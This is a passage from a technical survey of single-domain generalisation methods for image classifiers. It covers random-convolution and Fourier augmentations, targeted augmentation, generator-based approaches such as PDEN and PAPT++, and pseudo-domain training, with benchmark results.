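where $\hat y^{\,j}$ is the prediction for version $j$, $\bar y$ is the average of the three, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each draw of weights in effect creates a new pseudo-domain.

Small filters keep shapes because the same filter applies everywhere. Two identical patches of sky give identical outputs, whatever the weights, and two similar patches give similar ones. A patch of sky and a patch of elephant usually remain different, so the elephant's outline survives although its colour and skin texture change. Xu and colleagues make this precise by writing the filter as a random matrix $U$ and looking at how much it stretches the distance between two patches $p_i$ and $p_j$:

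$$r_{ij}=\frac{\|Up_i-Up_j\|}{\|p_i-p_j\|}.$$

If the ratio $r_{ij}$ were the same for every pair, the filter would preserve all relative distances. For 1,000 patches and weights of variance 1, the theorem gives only a loose range for the ratio, from 0.01 to 5.8, but in real images the middle 80% of the ratios fell between 0.56 and 2.87.

A filter of size 1 changes only colours, while a larger filter also scrambles any detail smaller than itself. A filter seven pixels wide is small relative to a photograph 224 pixels wide, but it covers more than a fifth of the width of a 32-pixel digit.

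On Digits, the mixing version averaged 72.9%, compared with 53.5% for ERM and 59.5% for M-ADA. Most of this gain seems to come from recolouring. Filtering only 10% of the images, with filters of size 1, raised the average to 69.2%. Ordinary colour jitter, which varies brightness, contrast and saturation, reached only 57.0%, probably because MNIST digits are grey, so changing their saturation does nothing, whereas a random filter can turn them any colour or make them darker than their background. Xu and colleagues chose the share of filtered images by accuracy on the four target collections, which is oracle validation, but the jump at 10% suggests the exact share matters little.

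RandConv also helps with changes of style. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs correctly classified 20.2% of a set of sketches after ordinary training and 30.7% after training with the mixing version. The unmixed version raised accuracy on artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes from 33.1% to 37.4%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs of those classes fell from 88.2% to 83.7%. Texture is useful for recognising photographs, so discarding it can lower accuracy in domains that resemble the source.

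### Progressive random convolutions

*Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (Choi, Das and colleagues, 2023) replaces the large filters with repeated small ones. The method draws one 3 × 3 filter for each batch of images and applies it one to ten times. Ten passes let a pixel influence others up to ten pixels away, but most of its influence stays close by. In one dimension, two passes of a three-pixel filter connect an output pixel to five input pixels, by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes, so the middle pixel usually counts most. This preserves shapes better than a single large filter, which gives distant pixels as much weight as near ones.

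Repeated filtering needs the same weights in every pass. On Digits, it reached 78.3% accuracy with the same weights but only 74.7%, no better than RandConv, with fresh weights in each pass. Choi and colleagues suggest that repeating the same weights gradually strengthens a single change, while fresh weights add unrelated distortions.

Their full method adds three things. It gives the outer weights of the filter less influence, and it lets the filter read from slightly displaced pixels, with displacements that vary smoothly across the image, so that strokes bend. It also randomises contrast by rescaling each colour channel $c$:

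$$x''_c=\gamma_c\,\frac{x'_c-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}+\beta_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ are random. A final squashing function keeps the pixel values between −1 and 1.

The next table gives their comparison with simpler augmentations. The PACS figures average over all four choices of source domain, with a ResNet-18.

| Augmentation | Digits | PACS |
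|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 52.0% | 63.2% |
| Random perspective | 46.9% | 61.3% |
| Random rotation | 48.7% | 62.0% |
| Greyscale | 52.2% | 64.2% |
| Colour jitter | 53.8% | 65.5% |
| RandAugment | 66.4% | 68.3% |
| RandConv | 74.8% | 67.5% |
| Repeated 3 × 3 filter | 78.3% | 68.4% |
| Full progressive method | 81.4% | 68.9% |

On both benchmarks, changing colour helped more than changing geometry, which fits how their domains differ. The large advantage of random convolutions on Digits almost disappeared on PACS, where RandAugment did slightly better than RandConv and came within 0.6 points of the full method. On VLCS, whose domains differ more in scene and viewpoint than in style, the full method beat RandConv by only 0.3 points with the same backbone. Choi and colleagues chose several settings because they gave high accuracy on Digits and PACS, so even the small differences on PACS may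 be slightly overstated.

The progressive method preserved source-domain accuracy better than RandConv. On held-out PACS images from the source domain, accuracy was 95.4% with ERM, 92.8% with RandConv and 95.5% with the full progressive method.

### Mixing edits and changing frequencies

Long chains of edits can ruin an image. *AugMix* (2019) keeps the object recognisable by running several short chains of simple edits separately and averaging the results. It also uses a consistency loss. TrivialAugment applies a single random edit, at a random strength, to each image. IPMix blends the training image with unrelated pictures, such as fractals, at the level of the whole image, patches and single pixels, and keeps the original label.

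Fourier methods alter an image's frequencies instead. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. Each pattern has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Outlines depend mostly on phase, while amplitude carries much of the style, such as colour balance and contrast. These methods therefore blend the amplitudes of two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ and keep the phase of the first:

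$$\mathcal A(\hat x)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal A(x_1)+\lambda\,\mathcal A(x_2),\qquad \mathcal P(\hat x)=\mathcal P(x_1).$$

In single-domain generalisation, $x_2$ must also come from the source domain, unless the designer invents the amplitudes. For example, blending two scans from the same scanner can only recombine styles that scanner already produces.

### Targeted augmentation

An augmentation can also remove useful information. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, consider wildlife photos taken by fixed cameras. The background is domain-specific because it differs from camera to camera. Some of its features are accidental, such as the number of trees in view, but it also reveals the habitat, which helps identify the animal. Elephants, for example, are much more likely in a Kenyan savanna than in a Guatemalan forest. They propose randomising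 the accidental features while preserving the habitat.

They analyse this idea in a linear model with four groups of features: core features, pure noise, robust domain-dependent features (the habitat) and spurious domain-dependent features (the trees). Each domain has hidden attributes $\mu_{\text{rob}}$ and $\mu_{\text{spu}}$, both drawn from $N(0,\tau^2I)$. Within a domain,

$$x_{\text{core}},\,x_{\text{noise}}\sim N(0,I),\qquad x_{\text{rob}}\sim N(\mu_{\text{rob}},\sigma^2I),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\sim N(\mu_{\text{spu}},\sigma^2I),$$

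$$y=\beta_{\text{core}}^\top x_{\text{core}}+\beta_{\text{rob}}^\top\mu_{\text{rob}}+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Over all domains, $x_{\text{spu}}$ has nothing to do with $y$. In a small sample of domains, though, it looks informative. If the only two savanna cameras happen to have three trees in view, a model can use the trees to recognise the savanna. More photographs from the same cameras would not correct this.

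Let $D$ be the number of training domains, $p_{\text{rob}}$ the number of robust domain-dependent features and $p_{\text{dom}}$ the number of all domain-dependent features. Let $\kappa=\tau^2/\sigma^2$, which Gao and colleagues take to be greater than 1, and let

$$C=\frac{\tau^2\kappa}{1+\kappa}\,\|\beta_{\text{rob}}\|^2 .$$

$C$ is the extra squared error of a model that ignores the robust domain-dependent features. The theorems assume unlimited data in each training domain and compare the expected error on new domains with that of the best linear model. The last column gives the bounds for 250 domains, with 5 robust features, 500 spurious ones and $\kappa=10$.

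| Augmentation | What it randomises | Extra error | With 250 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | At least $C(1-D/p_{\text{dom}})$ | At least $0.50C$ |
| Generic, such as flips | $x_{\text{noise}}$ | Same as none | At least $0.50C$ |
| Fully invariant | $x_{\text{rob}}$ and $x_{\text{spu}}$ | Exactly $C$ | $C$ |
| Targeted | $x_{\text{spu}}$ | Shrinks like $\log D/D$ | At most $0.04C$ |

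The first bound holds when there are fewer domains than domain-dependent features. Each domain supplies one point in a space of $p_{\text{dom}}$ dimensions, so $D$ domains leave $p_{\text{dom}}-D$ directions unexplored. On average, those directions contain a share $1-D/p_{\text{dom}}$ of what the model should learn. Generic augmentation does not help, because a model with unlimited data already ignores the noise. Full invariance removes the habitat along with the spurious features, and no number of extra domains can make up for that.

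Targeted augmentation leaves only $p_{\text{rob}}$ domain-dependent features to learn about. For any $r$ between 0 and 1, the extra error is at most

$$C\left(\frac1D+\frac{2(p_{\text{rob}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{rob}})}{D(1+\kappa r)^2}\right)\quad\text{if}\quad D>\frac{2(p_{\text{rob}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{rob}})}{(1-r)^2}.$$

A single domain never satisfies the condition on the right, which requires more than 100 domains when there are five robust features. With one domain, $\beta_{\text{rob}}^\top\mu_{\text{rob}}$ is the same number in every example, so the training data contain almost no information about how habitat affects the label. Preserving the habitat in the images therefore gives the model little to learn from.

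The alternatives to targeted augmentation did better in simulations with finite data. With 5,000 examples in total, generic augmentation reduced the error because it stopped the model from memorising examples by their noise. Full invariance also beat ordinary training when there were few domains, but fell behind as the number of domains grew. With many examples, targeted augmentation had a clear advantage even when the number of domains was outside the range covered by the proof.

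### Targeted augmentation on real data

Gao and colleagues then designed a targeted augmentation for each of three datasets, all with several training domains. The scores in the table are from unseen domains, with accuracy used for the tumour slides and macro F1 for the other two datasets. Macro F1 is the average over all species of a score that combines missed and false detections.

| Task | Training domains | Targeted augmentation | Best other method | Targeted |
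|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in photographs | 243 cameras | Paste the animal onto backgrounds from cameras that have recorded the same species | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 3 hospitals | Vary the colours of the two tissue stains | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Birds in recordings | 9 microphones | Paste the call onto recordings from the same region and vary the sound level | 31.8 | 37.8 |

The gains range from 3.2 to 15.2 points. Keeping the habitat helped, but augmentation that ignored it still beat training without augmentation. Pasting animals onto any background scored 34.7, compared with 30.2 without augmentation, and pasting bird calls onto recordings from any region scored 33.7, compared with 27.8.

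The tumour result is the most relevant to single-domain generalisation. Pathologists know how staining differs between laboratories, so a hospital can vary the stain colours in its own slides, whereas pasting animals onto other cameras' backgrounds requires images from more than one camera. But the benefit depends on the starting model. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model on the tumour slides, the augmentation raised its score only from 96.0% to 97.1%.

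### Targeted augmentation in frequency space

Designing an augmentation for each dataset takes expertise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, propose one recipe for all datasets. They blend the amplitudes of two images from different domains, as in the Fourier formula above, to get $\hat x_f$. They also blend the pixels, and then combine the two results:

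$$\hat x_p=(1-\lambda_1)x_1+\lambda_1x_2,\qquad \hat x=(1-\lambda_2)\hat x_f+\lambda_2\hat x_p .$$

The amplitude blend changes the style, and the pixel blend restores fine detail. Wang and colleagues first pretrain the network on unlabelled images from both the source and the target domains, so this is domain adaptation and not single-domain generalisation. Their experiments still show which part of the recipe does the work:

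| Version | Animals (F1) | Tumours | Birds (F1) | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blending | 31.2 | 91.4% | 30.1 | 49.5% |
| Pixels only | 29.1 | 69.8% | 32.4 | 50.5% |
| Amplitudes only | 34.2 | 95.3% | 35.1 | 58.5% |
| Both | 36.3 | 96.3% | 38.3 | 62.3% |

Amplitude blending accounts for most of the gain, and pixel blending alone greatly lowered the score on the tumour slides. The tumour score was already 91.4% without blending, higher than the 90.5% from stain variation in the earlier study, so pretraining on target images explains much of the difference between the two studies. On the other two shared datasets, the general recipe did about as well as the hand-designed augmentations.

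### Forgetting earlier augmentations

Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, argue that a network trained on many different transformations partly forgets some while it learns others, because the transformations push its weights in opposite directions. They trained a network on MNIST digits rotated by 45°, retrained it on digits rotated by another angle, and then measured its accuracy on the first set. Accuracy was 98.5% when the two angles differed by 10°, 92.1% at 30°, 62.4% at 50° and 25.2% at 90°. As the difference grew from 10° to 90°, the share of weights that received gradients of opposite sign from the two sets rose from 27% to 34%.

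This experiment exaggerates the problem, since augmentation normally mixes many transformations throughout training, so each one soon recurs. Forgetting between batches is still plausible, particularly for methods that apply one random filter to a whole batch.

Cho and Chunara's remedy is to average some of the network's weights with an earlier copy. At regular intervals, they take the 80% of weights that have changed most since the last saved copy $\theta_s$ and replace each with $(\theta+\theta_s)/2$, where $\theta$ is its current value. They compare this with replay, which stores earlier augmented images and trains on them again. Replay gave stronger results only when it stored more than half of the augmented images.

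| Benchmark | ERM | RandAugment | RandAugment with replay | RandAugment with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 49.3% | 71.8% | 73.7% | 78.9% |
| PACS (photographs as source) | 46.4% | 49.5% | 52.2% | 58.4% |
| Office-Home | 53.9% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 59.5% |
| VLCS | 76.9% | 72.4% | 73.8% | 78.2% |
| TerraIncognita | 20.6% | 23.2% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

RandAugment alone was worse than no augmentation on Office-Home and VLCS, but adding weight averaging made it better than no augmentation on both. Forgetting is less certain to have caused the drops, because averaging weights over the course of training can improve generalisation by itself, and replay, which addresses forgetting most directly, recovered much less accuracy. Cho and Chunara chose the 80% by comparing accuracies on the target domains, but this probably had a small effect, since averaging all the weights gave 77.8%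 on Digits and 57.0% on PACS.

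## Trained generators of new domains

Several methods train a network to produce altered images instead of using random transformations, which someone has to choose and which do not adapt to what the classifier has already learned. Earlier methods train this network on source data alone, while more recent ones start from an image generator pretrained on web data.

### Learning to Diversify

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization*, train a small style module alongside the classifier. The module passes each image through several parallel branches. Each branch applies a convolution with random weights, adjusts the result and turns it back into an image with a second random convolution. The module learns only the adjustment,

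$$f'_k=\sigma_k\,\frac{f_k-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the output of the first convolution in branch $k$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and spread, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are learned. The new image is a randomly weighted mixture of the branches.

Let $z$ be the backbone's features for an original image and $z^+$ its features for the altered version. The module tries to lower the mutual information between them, which measures how much $z$ reveals about $z^+$. This quantity is hard to compute, so an extra network $q$ learns to predict $z^+$ from $z$, and the module minimises the estimate

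$$\hat I=\frac1N\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(z_i^+\mid z_i)-\frac1N\sum_{j}\log q(z_j^+\mid z_i)\Big].$$

The first term measures how well an original image predicts its own altered version, and the second measures how well it predicts altered images in general. The estimate is near zero if an original contains no specific information about its own altered version.

Taken to the extreme, this would destroy the label. With ten equally common digits, if $z$ and $z^+$ both reveal the digit, they share at least $\ln 10\approx2.3$ units of information. Anything lower means that some altered digits have become unrecognisable. The module therefore also minimises the distance between the average features of the original and altered images in each class, a quantity called the class-conditional maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The two sides of the training loop are

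$$\text{module: }\min\ \hat I+\beta L_{\text{MMD}},\qquad \text{classifier: }\min\ L_{\text{class}}+\alpha_1L_{\text{con}}+\alpha_2L_q .$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss on original and altered images. $L_{\text{con}}$ is a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same class together regardless of style, and $L_q$ trains the predictor $q$. Training alternates between the two sides.

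With photographs from PACS as the source and AlexNet as the backbone, average accuracy was 55.2%, compared with 46.4% for ERM. Most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 58.4%. The learned part of the module contributed little. The average was 53.5% without the learned adjustment and 53.6% without the mutual-information term. Removing the contrastive loss lowered the average more, to 51.1%.

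### Adding domains in rounds

*Progressive Domain Expansion Network for Single Domain Generalization* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduces PDEN, which trains a series of generators, each of which adds one pseudo-domain. The generator $G$ is an autoencoder. Random noise $n$ sets the mean and spread of the features between its encoder and decoder, so each draw of noise gives an image a different style. If the expected changes are geometric, a network that shifts and warps images can replace the autoencoder.

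The generator minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The classification loss on $G(x,n)$ with the old label.
- A cycle loss, $\|x-G'(G(x,n))\|$, where a second network $G'$ tries to recover the original image.
- An adversarial loss, $-\log(1-p)$. Here $p$ is the probability that the model correctly matches an original image to its altered version within a batch.
- A diversity loss, $-\|G(x,n_1)-G(x,n_2)\|$, which rewards different images for different noise.

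Li and colleagues intend the first two losses to keep the images "safe", meaning that the images preserve their class, and the last two to make them useful. The model minimises $-\log p$, so it learns to recognise an image across styles, while the generator is trained to make this harder. The generator minimises $-\log(1-p)$, whose slope stays close to 1 as the generator succeeds and $p$ approaches 0. Minimising $\log p$ would be simpler, but its slope is $1/p$, which explodes as $p$ approaches 0.

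Each round has three steps:

1. Start a new generator with random weights and train it jointly with the classifier.
2. Pass the source images through it to produce a pseudo-domain.
3. Add the pseudo-domain to the training set and retrain the classifier, using the classification and contrastive losses.

On Digits, the target accuracy of Li and colleagues' method rose quickly over the first few rounds and then levelled off, and they used 20 rounds. M-ADA's accuracy peaked at three rounds, so the images generated by Li and colleagues' method seem to keep their classes better than M-ADA's adversarial ones.

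| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.8% | 52.7% | 39.7% | 76.9% | 49.3% |
| RandAugment | 54.8% | 74.1% | 59.6% | 77.3% | 66.4% |
| Learning to Diversify | 62.9% | 87.3% | 63.7% | 84.0% | 74.5% |
| PDEN | 62.2% | 82.2% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 74.8% |

The two trained generators score almost the same on Digits, about 25 points above ERM, although their criteria are nearly opposite. Learning to Diversify penalises altered images that reveal the original, while PDEN's cycle loss rewards altered images from which a network can recover the original. In the previous section's experiments, plain random convolutions gained 19 to 23 points over their own ERM baselines and the progressive version gained 29, so training the generator has no clear advantage on Digits.

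PDEN scored higher than RandAugment overall on the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10-C (77.5% against 74.9%), but not on every type of corruption. It scored 81.3% on one kind of noise, where RandAugment scored 56.0%, but only 69.6% on fog, where RandAugment scored 86.0%. Li and colleagues also trained models to label every pixel in computer-generated street scenes, and scored them by how much the predicted and true regions overlapped. With a highway at dawn as the source, the average score in two other towns rose from 18.7 with ERM to 32.2 with PDEN. With a highway in spring as the source, it rose only from 35.0 to 38.5.

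PDEN's first loss could discourage the generator from changing a strong spurious feature in the source. If the classifier recognises digits by their colour, a recoloured digit has a high classification loss, so this loss favours keeping the colour. Experiments on MNIST do not test this because its digits are grey. The range of possible styles also depends on the generator's architecture and the source images. For example, a generator trained only on photographs of dogs is unlikely to produce images that resemble people's drawings of dogs.

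### Generating images from text

Text-to-image models can produce drawings because they have learned from captioned drawings. Most current ones use diffusion. *Latent* diffusion models first compress an image into a smaller array $z_0$. During training, they add random noise $\epsilon$ to it,

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as the step $t$ increases, so that later steps are noisier. A network receives $z_t$, the step number and an encoding of the caption, and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To generate an image from a prompt such as "a sketch of an elephant", the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. The prompt influences every prediction, so the array gradually comes to represent an elephant in a sketched style. A decoder then turns the array into pixels.

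Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, used Stable Diffusion, a widely available model of this type, for single-domain generalisation. They edited source images by adding noise and removing it guided by a new prompt, then trained an ordinary classifier on the originals and the edits. Across four benchmarks, edits made with prompts that simply named a domain and a class beat the best of ten conventional augmentation methods by 5 points with a ResNet-50. The best conventional method beat ERM by only 1.1 points. On DomainNet, where conventional augmentation barely helped, the edits gained about 5.5 points over ERM.

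These prompts named the target domains. A user who knows that the classifier will have to handle sketches can name sketches in the prompt, but strictly speaking, the targets in SDG are unknown.

### PAPT: learning the prompts

*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* introduces PAPT, which learns prompts instead of relying on written descriptions of each domain. The paper's reasons are that nobody can list every possible domain and some styles are hard to put into words. It claims to be the first to use text-to-image models for SDG, but the work by Yuan and colleagues came more than two years earlier.

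A prompt enters the generator as a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word. PAPT leaves the generator's weights unchanged and learns new vectors, which act as invented words:

1. For each class, learn a vector that stands in for the class name in "a photo of a …". Training chooses the vector that best helps the generator remove noise from source images of that class.
2. Start a memory bank of styles with a few written ones, such as watercolour and oil painting.
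3. Learn a new style vector for the prompt "a photo of a … in the style of …". One loss keeps the image close to its class and another is meant to move it away from the stored styles.
4. Add the new style to the bank and repeat. The experiments use a bank of five styles.
5. Train the classifier on the source images and the generated ones.

The loss meant to encourage new styles is $\sum_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the estimated probability that an image belongs to stored style $i$. As printed, the formula does not quite match this purpose, because the probabilities are shares of similarity among the stored styles, so they always sum to 1 and cannot all be small. With three styles, an image equally similar to each has a loss of $3\ln\frac13\approx-3.3$, while one with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a loss of about $-9.2$. Minimising the loss therefore favours images that clearly belong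 to one stored style over images that belong to none.

The choice of starting styles made little difference on PACS, where three sets gave averages between 72.1% and 72.7%. However, all three sets included a style close to a PACS domain, such as oil painting, ink drawing or line art, so these results do not show what would happen if the designer did not know what the target domains looked like.

### PAPT++: searching for difficult images

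PAPT chooses new styles without checking whether they are difficult for the classifier. *PAPT++* adds this check by applying distributionally robust optimisation to the images a generator can produce. It adjusts, in two stages, a small set of extra weights inside Stable Diffusion.

The first stage produces reference images for each class from the prompt "a photo of a …" with the class name filled in. It rewards images that match the prompt, according to a model trained on human preferences, and penalises images of the same class for having similar features. The result is 32 varied references per class. The second stage trains a classifier on the source and then repeats the following steps for eight rounds:

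1. Freeze the classifier and adjust the generator to minimise $L_{\text{den}}-\lambda L_{\text{risk}}$.
2. Generate 16 new images per class.
3. Retrain the classifier on the source images and the generated ones.

$L_{\text{risk}}$ is the classifier's average loss on generated images, and the generator is trained to produce images that raise it. Training on this term alone would reward a "dog" that no longer looks like a dog. $L_{\text{den}}$ is the generator's error when it removes noise from the reference images. Keeping this error low limits how far the generator can drift from the class, but does not ensure that every new image still shows that class.

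The method comes with a bound on the target risk. For equally common classes, it has the form

$$R^T\le \hat R_{\text{gen}}+\varepsilon+\frac{L_{\max}}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\rho_k+\Delta,$$

where $\hat R_{\text{gen}}$ is the loss on the generated images, $\varepsilon$ allows for an imperfect search and $\Delta$ for the finite number of images. $C$ is the number of classes and $L_{\max}$ the largest possible loss. The coverage gap $\rho_k$ is the distance between the target images of class $k$ and the closest distribution that the generator can produce within the drift limit. Nobody can measure it without target data. The distance is also a strict one: if real and generated sketches never coincide, $\rho_k$ is 1 however similar they look, and the bound then allows the worst possible loss.

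### Results by source domain

The next table compares both methods with the earlier method that had the highest average in PAPT's own comparison. The backbone is ResNet-18 for PACS and VLCS, and ResNet-50 for Office-Home.

| Benchmark | Source | Best earlier method | PAPT | PAPT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Art | 78.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| | Cartoon | 82.7% | 78.6% | 80.5% |
| | Photo | 60.1% | 62.1% | 61.1% |
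| | Sketch | 62.9% | 80.3% | 82.2% |
| | Average | 71.1% | 72.7% | 73.4% |
| VLCS | VOC2007 | 76.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| | LabelMe | 69.4% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| | Caltech101 | 48.0% | 69.7% | 71.4% |
| | SUN09 | 61.7% | 76.0% | 75.1% |
| | Average | 63.8% | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Office-Home | Average | 58.3% | 62.0% | 65.4% |

On VLCS, PAPT's reported score is 73.37%, compared with 63.82% for that earlier method and 61.95% for the same classifier trained on source data alone. A later method listed in *PAPT++* reached 67.5%, so PAPT's lead over it is smaller but still large.

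PAPT's advantage over the earlier method varies greatly with the source domain. On PACS, its whole average advantage comes from training on sketches, and it was 9 points worse when trained on art. On Office-Home, it gained most when trained on clipart (68.3% against 55.7%) and did worse when trained on real photographs (60.9% against 64.5%). Both patterns make sense if the generator mainly supplies realistic images, which sketches and clipart lack.

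PAPT's ablation supports this explanation:

| Training images | PACS | PACS, sketch source | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 46.6% | 27.5% | 62.0% |
| Adding images from "a photo of a …" with the class name | 58.8% | 66.9% | 68.3% |
| Learned class prompts and written styles | 66.3% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Adding one learned style | 70.2% | 77.6% | 72.5% |
| Adding further learned styles | 72.7% | 80.3% | 73.4% |

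The plain prompt, which involves no learning, accounts for more than half of the improvement on VLCS and about three quarters of it when sketches are the source. Without the learned prompts, it still beat the best earlier method in PAPT's comparison on VLCS. VLCS consists of four photo collections, so asking for a photo of each class produces images much like the targets. The learned prompts improve results further, particularly on PACS.

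The ablation of PAPT++ separates its parts in a similar way:

| Version | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| No search for difficult images ($\lambda=0$) | 72.7% | 72.3% |
| No drift limit | 70.7% | 71.7% |
| No reference stage | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| No diversity term for the references | 68.2% | 72.0% |
| References only, without the rounds | 67.5% | 71.4% |

On PACS, the rounds add 5.9 points, or 5.2 without the search for difficult images, so fresh images and repeated training probably explain most of the gain. The search made the generated images barely harder for the classifier that guided it, whose loss rose from 0.78 to 0.79, but the loss of a separate classifier rose from 6.05 to 6.70.

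The drift limit had a clearer effect. CLIP assigned 87.5% of the generated images to the intended class with the limit and 61.8% without it. Even with the limit, about one image in eight may have had a doubtful label.

The best strength for the search also depends on the benchmark. Making $\lambda$ 250 times as large raised the average to 75.3% on PACS but lowered it to 71.3% on VLCS. Each change is larger than the lead of PAPT++ over PAPT on that benchmark, and a user without target data could not tell which value to choose.

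On CIFAR-10-C, PAPT++ averaged 82.3%, PAPT 74.1% and ERM 68.9%. Much of PAPT++'s lead over ERM looks like a general improvement in recognising the ten classes. It already led by 14.5 points at the mildest level of corruption, and its accuracy fell by 21 points between the mildest and most severe levels, compared with 16 for ERM.

### Knowledge from outside the source domain

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web. These include paintings, drawings and photographs of ordinary objects, and a caption such as "sketch of a dog" works much like a class label on an image from another domain. When PAPT or PAPT++ adds generated images to the source, the classifier receives information from beyond the source domain, so the proof that one domain cannot reveal the core features does not apply.

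PAPT++ makes the references using only the class names, not the source images. The source affects later images only through the classifier's mistakes. Training a classifier on generated images alone would help show how much the source adds, but neither PAPT nor PAPT++ reports such a result.

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, propose another test, which compares generated images with real ones retrieved from the generator's training data by caption or by similarity to the class name. Their reason is that generated images cannot contain more information about the training data than the data themselves do. In recognising aircraft models, a pretrained CLIP model scored 64.9%. Fine-tuning it on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. Retrieved images did at least as well as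 generated ones on all five tasks, partly because the generator blurred images and got details of the classes wrong.

Those experiments do not concern SDG, and all of them started from a CLIP model already trained on LAION. But Yuan and colleagues also tried retrieval on SDG benchmarks and benchmarks with spurious features, and found it competitive with generation in several cases. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the web data, however the classifier gets access to it. The single-domain comparisons for PAPT and PAPT++ include no retrieval baseline. Most of the competing methods used the source images and a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, without a generator, so the scores do not show whether PAPT's way of using web data is better than a simpler one.

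There are good reasons to use a generator, at least for someone who simply needs a working classifier. The classifier never trains on the benchmark's target images, and a hospital or company can download the same generator today. Nearly all SDG methods already use outside data through a pretrained backbone, so banning only generators would be arbitrary. Geng and colleagues add that generated images remain useful when the original collection is private or too large to download.

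The objection is that a higher score does not show that a method has found core features from one source, because only the labelled data come from a single domain, as with a pretrained backbone. The score may show only that the generator had already learned the target styles. Generators have learned many styles for dogs and chairs, but they might have learned little about images from an unusual medical scanner.

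The generator can help with images quite unlike typical web photographs, but the evidence is mixed. On TerraIncognita's wildlife-camera images, with three locations as sources and the fourth as the target, PAPT++ averaged 55.2% and ERM 46.1%. However, PAPT++ scored lower than ERM at one location, with 52.7% against 56.9%, and *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* lists a score of 55.4% for SMOS, an earlier method.

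Test data could also leak more directly, because the benchmarks are public and the generator's training data could include some of the test images or near copies of them. Geng and colleagues removed such duplicates from their retrieved images before training. Neither *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* nor *PAPT++* reports a check for overlap between the generator's training data and the target domains. Removing duplicates would deal with copied images, but the generator would still have learned from thousands of other sketches and paintings. Testing on images from a new scanner or camera, collected after the generator's training data, would come closer to the problem SDG is meant to solve.

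## Training objectives that favour stable features

The methods in this section alter the loss, the layers or the optimiser to change what the network learns from the training images, whereas most of the earlier methods change the images themselves. Since data from one source domain are not enough to identify the core features, each method in this section relies on an assumption about them.

### Pseudo-domains and multi-source algorithms

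One approach treats altered images as if they came from other domains, so that algorithms designed for several sources can run on one. Enomoto does this in three steps:

1. Choose a set of transformations.
2. Apply each of them to every image in a batch and keep the labels. Each altered copy of the batch is a pseudo-domain.
3. Compute the loss of a multi-source algorithm on the pseudo-domains and update the network.

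Enomoto also built a benchmark for this approach, PseudoDomainBed, by adapting Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's testing software, DomainBed. PseudoDomainBed gives every method the same backbone and training settings, and selects models by their accuracy on held-out source images. The next table gives results for a ResNet-50. SD is spectral decoupling, Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on large outputs, and IPMix is the augmentation that blends in unrelated pictures.

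| Training | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.6% | 56.3% | 53.4% | 32.2% | 50.6% |
| IPMix as ordinary augmentation | 64.6% | 65.9% | 55.6% | 34.9% | 55.2% |
| ERM on the originals and two IPMix pseudo-domains | 64.6% | 63.4% | 55.1% | 36.6% | 54.9% |
| SD on the same images | 65.6% | 64.1% | 56.7% | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| ERM with three style pseudo-domains added | 64.9% | 69.9% | 55.4% | 31.1% | 55.3% |
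| SD with three style pseudo-domains added | 61.4% | 69.7% | 55.6% | 30.5% | 54.3% |

The best combination beats ERM by 5.3 points, but ERM trained on the same pseudo-domains already gains 4.3 without comparing domains. Spectral decoupling adds the remaining point, also without comparing domains, because it penalises large outputs regardless of the image's domain.

The three style transformations turn photographs into paintings, cartoons and edge drawings to imitate the domains of PACS. Adding them raised ERM's accuracy on PACS by 6.5 points but lowered it on TerraIncognita by 5.5 points, to below its accuracy with no pseudo-domains. Enomoto always left out the transformation that imitated the target domain, but the other two were still chosen with PACS in mind. Enomoto warns that testing only on PACS could reward methods that handle only changes of style.

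In a test of 14 multi-source algorithms on VLCS, most beat ERM when the pseudo-domain came from IPMix, random convolutions or TrivialAugment, but the meta-learning algorithm MLDG did worse than ERM with every transformation. Gains were small on a large dataset. Spectral decoupling with pseudo-domains averaged 37.2% accuracy across several altered versions of ImageNet, compared with 36.9% for IPMix alone.

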